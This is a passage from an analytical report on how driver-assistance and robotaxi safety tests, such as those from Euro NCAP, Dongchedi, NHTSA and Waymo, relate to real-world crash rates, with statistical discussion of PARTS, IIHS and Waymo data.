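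Testers could detect narrow tuning by adding nearby values that are no harder. For the cut-in, they might use 75 and 45 km/h, keeping the same gap and the same 30 km/h closing speed. A car that can handle cut-ins in general should do about equally well at the published speeds and the new ones. If a car avoided a collision in 19 of 20 runs at the published speeds but only 12 of 20 at the new ones, luck would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

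Keeping test values undisclosed would also discourage narrow tuning, but only for one round of testing. Dongchedi's videos showed its scenarios in detail, and the presenters expected Chinese brands to reduce the risk in those situations through software updates. Results from a repeat of the same 15 scenarios would therefore partly reflect how closely each company had tuned its software to them.

Organisers can also change tests, as well as keeping them hidden. Euro NCAP now overhauls its protocols every three years, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This makes it harder for manufacturers to prepare for a fixed list of tests, but it also means that a 2025 grade cannot be compared directly with one from 2028. Adriano Palao Bernal, who manages Euro NCAP's driver assistance tests, says they "can barely scratch the surface" of what drivers meet on real roads.

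### Which differences to trust

Tesla's lead on the Dongchedi motorway is probably real for those scenarios and that software, but the same can't be said of either Tesla's lead over any single car with three passes. The two Teslas together passed 10 of 12 runs, compared with 34 of 171 for all the other cars. If the runs were independent and every car equally good, Tesla would do this well less than once in 10,000 times. That remains convincing even after allowing for Tesla being singled out from more than 20 brands only after the results were known. The true odds are less extreme because both Teslas faced the same six scenarios. Excluding other brands' weaker cars from some hard scenarios would, if anything, have made the rest of the field look better.

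In the city, the evidence for a Tesla lead is much weaker. The two Teslas passed 13 of 18 runs, and the other cars passed 90 of 215. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is about 0.02, before allowing for the fact that Tesla was singled out after the results were known. Several other models scored higher than the Model 3. The differences in the middle of both tables are too small to guide a purchase.

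Differences in design are more reliable because they do not depend on how a car brakes in a single run. A car without a driver-monitoring camera will lack one on every run. Euro NCAP gave the Model S 30% for Assistance Competence, 32 points below the next-lowest score, while the other eight cars are all within 23 points of each other. The gap between "Very good" and "Moderate" in that round is also substantial, but a few points can decide between neighbouring grades, as they did for the Mazda and the Volvo.

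These differences can disappear quickly. Huang (2025) tested ten companies' systems in the third quarter of 2025 and found smaller gaps between them than in the first quarter. A buyer should therefore check which model, assistance package and software version a rating covers. If the software has changed substantially since the test, the score may no longer apply.

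## Whether test results predict crashes on the road

A rating is useful only if cars that score better also crash less. Researchers call this predictive validity. To demonstrate it for a driving test, they need a score for each system, a crash rate for each system under comparable driving conditions, and enough systems to distinguish a pattern from luck.

If test scores had nothing to do with safety, the rankings of three companies by score and by crash rate would still match one time in six. With four companies they would match one time in 24, so four is the smallest number for which even a perfect match would fall below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

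Studies often compare the crash rates of cars with and without a technology, which is easier than checking whether test scores predict crashes. A large difference shows that the technology works, but not that test scores distinguish good versions from poor ones. Cars with automatic emergency braking would still crash less than cars without it even if a laboratory assigned braking scores at random.

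### Crashes with and without emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the best system for studying whether test results predict crashes, because millions of cars have it and standard tests have existed for years. It is a Level 0 system, so the results do not apply directly to driver assistance or automated driving.

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. One of them, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 American states.

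Police reports do not show how far each car had driven, so the analysts used a method called quasi-induced exposure. They counted crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead, which emergency braking should prevent, and crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which emergency braking should not affect. They used the second count to measure how much the cars were driven in traffic.

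| | Ran into the car ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Cars without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The estimated reduction is one minus the ratio of these ratios:

$$1 - \frac{0.316}{0.756} \approx 58\%.$$

Some of that 58% reduction comes from other differences between the cars, since those with emergency braking are newer and may have different drivers. After adjusting for driver age and gender, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type, model year and other factors, PARTS put the reduction at 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

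The narrow interval covers only random error. Almost every recent model has emergency braking, so for model years from 2020 the analysts had to assume that cars without it would have kept improving at the earlier rate. They also assumed that emergency braking does not make a car more likely to be hit from behind. If sudden braking raised that risk by 5%, the true reduction would be about 46%.

An earlier PARTS study of 13 states also found 49%, according to US DOT's *Large-Scale Analysis Using Data from 13 States* (2023). The two studies share a method and much of their data, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between independent studies would. IIHS measured exposure differently, using crashes per registered vehicle per year, and found that emergency braking cut rear-end crash rates by 43% for pickup trucks, according to FI Magazine. PARTS found a smaller benefit for full-size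 pickups than for other vehicles, and no significant benefit for the heaviest ones.

The benefit also depends on the kind of crash and the kind of system. The table combines both 2025 studies. The second is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*.

| System | Type of crash | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Running into the car ahead, any severity | 49% |
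| Emergency braking | The same, with a moderate or worse injury | 55% |
| Emergency braking | The same, with a serious or fatal injury | 42% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4% |

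Lane centring, in the last row, is the feature closest to the Level 2 systems that consumer organisations rate. PARTS data show only whether a car left the factory with a feature, and some drivers turn lane systems off. If half of drivers do, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% for those who leave the system on.

### Do cars that fail the tests crash more?

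The January study also compared test results with crashes, which is much closer to a check of predictive validity. It used two tests from the US New Car Assessment Program, as they were before the programme's November 2024 update. In the first, the driver brakes too gently and the car has to add the missing force. In the second, the driver does nothing and the car has to slow by a required amount as it approaches a slower vehicle. The study used the version of this test in which the car travels at 45 mph and the vehicle ahead at 20 mph.

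Models that failed either test had less effective emergency braking on the road. So these tests appear to identify some of the weaker systems.

It is less clear how much better models that pass the test perform on the road. Models with no recorded result did better than the average for all cars with emergency braking, but PARTS advises caution about this group because the results may be missing for many reasons. The analysts also counted a model as failing if any version failed. Some cars in the failing group may therefore have had good emergency braking, which would make the measured difference between passing and failing models too small.

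Vehicle weight could have the opposite effect. The study found that emergency braking was about 4% more effective for each 1,000-pound reduction in vehicle weight. If the failing models were mostly heavy pickups, part of their poor record could come from their weight or from how people use them. The analysts could not rule this out because they examined each factor's effect on emergency braking separately.

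A pass/fail test also cannot rank the cars that pass. As more models pass, buyers learn less from it, even if it identified bad systems well when they were common. These results concern two NHTSA tests, so they do not validate Euro NCAP's scores or the IIHS ratings, which use different procedures.

Test conditions also limit how well results predict crashes. On the road, emergency braking was less effective in the dark, on wet roads and on bends, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry. A test with a dummy car on a dry, straight track in daylight would not show these differences. A later PARTS study, summarised in MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, examines such conditions in more detail but does not estimate overall effectiveness.

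### Why the public cannot see differences between makers

PARTS could probably go further and compare test scores with crash records model by model. Its data cover 168 models, so an average model with emergency braking would have about 690 crashes in which it ran into the car ahead. The following estimates assume the average benefit and ignore uncertainty about the cars without the system:

| Crashes counted | Average number per model | 95% range for one model's reduction |
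|---|---|---|
| Any severity | 690 | 44% to 53% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 50 | 41% to 66% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 6 | 73% fewer to 27% more |

The data could therefore separate a good system from a poor one on all crashes combined, though not on the most serious ones. But the partnership keeps its members' results anonymous and publishes figures for a type of vehicle only if at least three carmakers contributed models. Carmakers might not share their data otherwise, but these rules prevent outsiders from checking whether the best-scoring brand in a test also has the best brakes on the road.

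### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

For automated driving, the most detailed evidence comes from Waymo. Before it releases new software, the company compares its system's collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). The model has the same role as the reference drivers in UN Regulation No. 157.

An attentive driver is a much higher standard than the average driver. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 28 metres. A driver looking at a phone who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 48 metres. An automated car that stops in 35 metres would prevent many of the crashes that distracted drivers have, which could lower a city's crash rate. But if an obstacle appeared 30 metres ahead, the car would still fail a test that uses the attentive driver as the standard, because that driver would stop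 in time.

Waymo's road record therefore can't directly confirm these test results, because the two use different human benchmarks. The road record compares Waymo's crash rate with that of all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says a crash rate for attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

A rough calculation with invented shares shows how much this might matter. If attentive, sober people drove 90% of the miles but had only 40% of the injury crashes, their rate would be about 1.7 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for all drivers. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 60% lower. Attentive, sober drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average before Waymo's advantage disappeared.

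### Waymo's road record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, it had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes. It had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, or about 3 instead of 58.

The human benchmark depends on several judgements, including how to count crashes that are never reported to the police. About a third of human injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to include them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. Waymo did not apply the correction to its result for serious injuries or to the separate 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

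Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, handled the same problem by removing crashes from the automated cars' total instead of adding them to the human total. They read the reports on automated cars and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, they found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction for injury crashes. The two methods therefore give almost the same result for injury crashes, although both rely on mileage that Waymo publishes itself.

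The IIHS and Waymo estimates differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS's reduction is 35% and Waymo's is 90%. They count different crashes, but another likely reason is that IIHS calculated the human rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts tend to have more crashes. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than for humans, but from a small sample.

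Waymo's cars are newer than average, which could also explain part of its advantage. An insurance claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re suggests that the effect is small. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

Waymo's reduction in crashes compared with human drivers varies widely by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected from human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against 169 expected, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. A test suite made up of hazards in front of the car would predict how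 often the car hits other vehicles better than how often they hit it.

The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it does not show how Waymo's cars perform on motorways, where they entered closed lanes in 2026.

### Why one company's record does not validate a shared suite

Waymo's cars pass the company's tests and then crash less often than human drivers do. This would happen if the tests were good at predicting crashes, but it would also happen if the tests were too easy and the cars were safe for other reasons. To tell which is true, researchers would need to compare the crash rates of systems with different test scores. Waymo does not put software on the road if it fails, so there is no crash rate for failed software to use in the comparison.

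Comparing successive versions of Waymo's software would avoid this problem, since some presumably score better than others. But if one version had a 20% lower injury crash rate than another, Waymo would need to drive about 530 million miles with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost twice the distance its cars had driven by June 2026 with all versions combined.

Differences between companies may be larger and easier to detect. Validating a shared suite would require several companies to take the same tests and publish both their scores and their crash rates. Waymo has published its crash rates, but there are no public scores on a common suite to compare them with.

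### Why federal crash reports do not rank companies

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required American companies to report crashes involving vehicles with Level 2 or higher automation. NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects. The number of reports in the resulting database is a poor guide to how companies compare on safety.

One crash can produce several records. General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, and the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers reported crashes that Waymo had reported too. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records on Level 4 vehicles, which described only 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash occurred. Of the 736 that remained, they judged that people would have reported only 159, or 22%, to the police.

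The share of reports that involved a crash worth reporting to the police was 35% for Cruise and about 18% for the other companies. Dividing the number of such crashes by these shares suggests that Cruise had roughly 30% as many reports as Waymo, but it had 56% as many crashes worth reporting to the police (50 against 89).

Those 50 crashes don't give a crash rate, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. Companies also differ in how they operate. A person was supervising the system in 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes, and a supervisor can prevent crashes that would happen in a driverless car.

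Even with the mileage, the ranking can change twice. Consider two invented companies, one in Phoenix and one in San Francisco, and compare them with Waymo's human benchmarks for those cities:

| | Company A, Phoenix | Company B, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 60 | 12 |
| Driverless miles | 40 million | 4 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Human drivers in the same city | 1.95 | 6.71 |
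| Compared with human drivers | 23% fewer | 55% fewer |

Company A has had five times as many crashes as company B, but half as many per mile. B does better than A when each is compared with local drivers, but this ranking is uncertain because B has had only 12 crashes. If both companies were equally good by this measure, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Differences in police reporting can also distort the local benchmark. If the police in San Francisco record minor injuries that the police in Phoenix ignore, human drivers in San Francisco will look worse than they are, and company B will look better by comparison.

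### Rules for a fair comparison

The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist sets out good practice for comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. Work to turn it into an international standard has begun. One of its main recommendations is to reconcile the different ways companies and human drivers report crashes. Its lead author, J. M. Scanlon, also led the paper behind Waymo's human benchmarks, so independent scrutiny of the checklist would be useful.

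A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right comparison is the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, which is often confused with the number of crashes. In 2022, American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company with a rate of 2.5 would look about a third worse than human drivers on the first figure, when it is actually about a quarter better.

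The checklist also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The same difference in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in the crash rate. A fleet that averages 1 million miles between crashes, where human drivers average 750,000, has 25% fewer crashes per mile. A fleet that averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000 has 50% fewer, although the difference is 250,000 miles in both cases.

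Comparing crash rates between companies, or with human drivers, also requires a common definition of a crash. In 41% of the collisions Waymo had to report, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, which brought it closer to the rules for human drivers. Counts from before and after the change are not comparable, so a fall in reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

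Mileage is the most important missing data. It would have to be broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. Waymo (2023) argues that comparisons between companies also need to account for road type, traffic, pedestrians, weather and hours of operation. Mileage for human drivers is seldom available in that much detail. For example, Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

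Better reporting would also replace a lot of manual work. Two of the three IIHS researchers had to agree on how to classify each incident, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

Researchers could detect large differences between companies fairly soon if the companies used common definitions and published their mileage. For example, if a rival drove on the same streets as Waymo and had twice its injury crash rate, about 13 million miles would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
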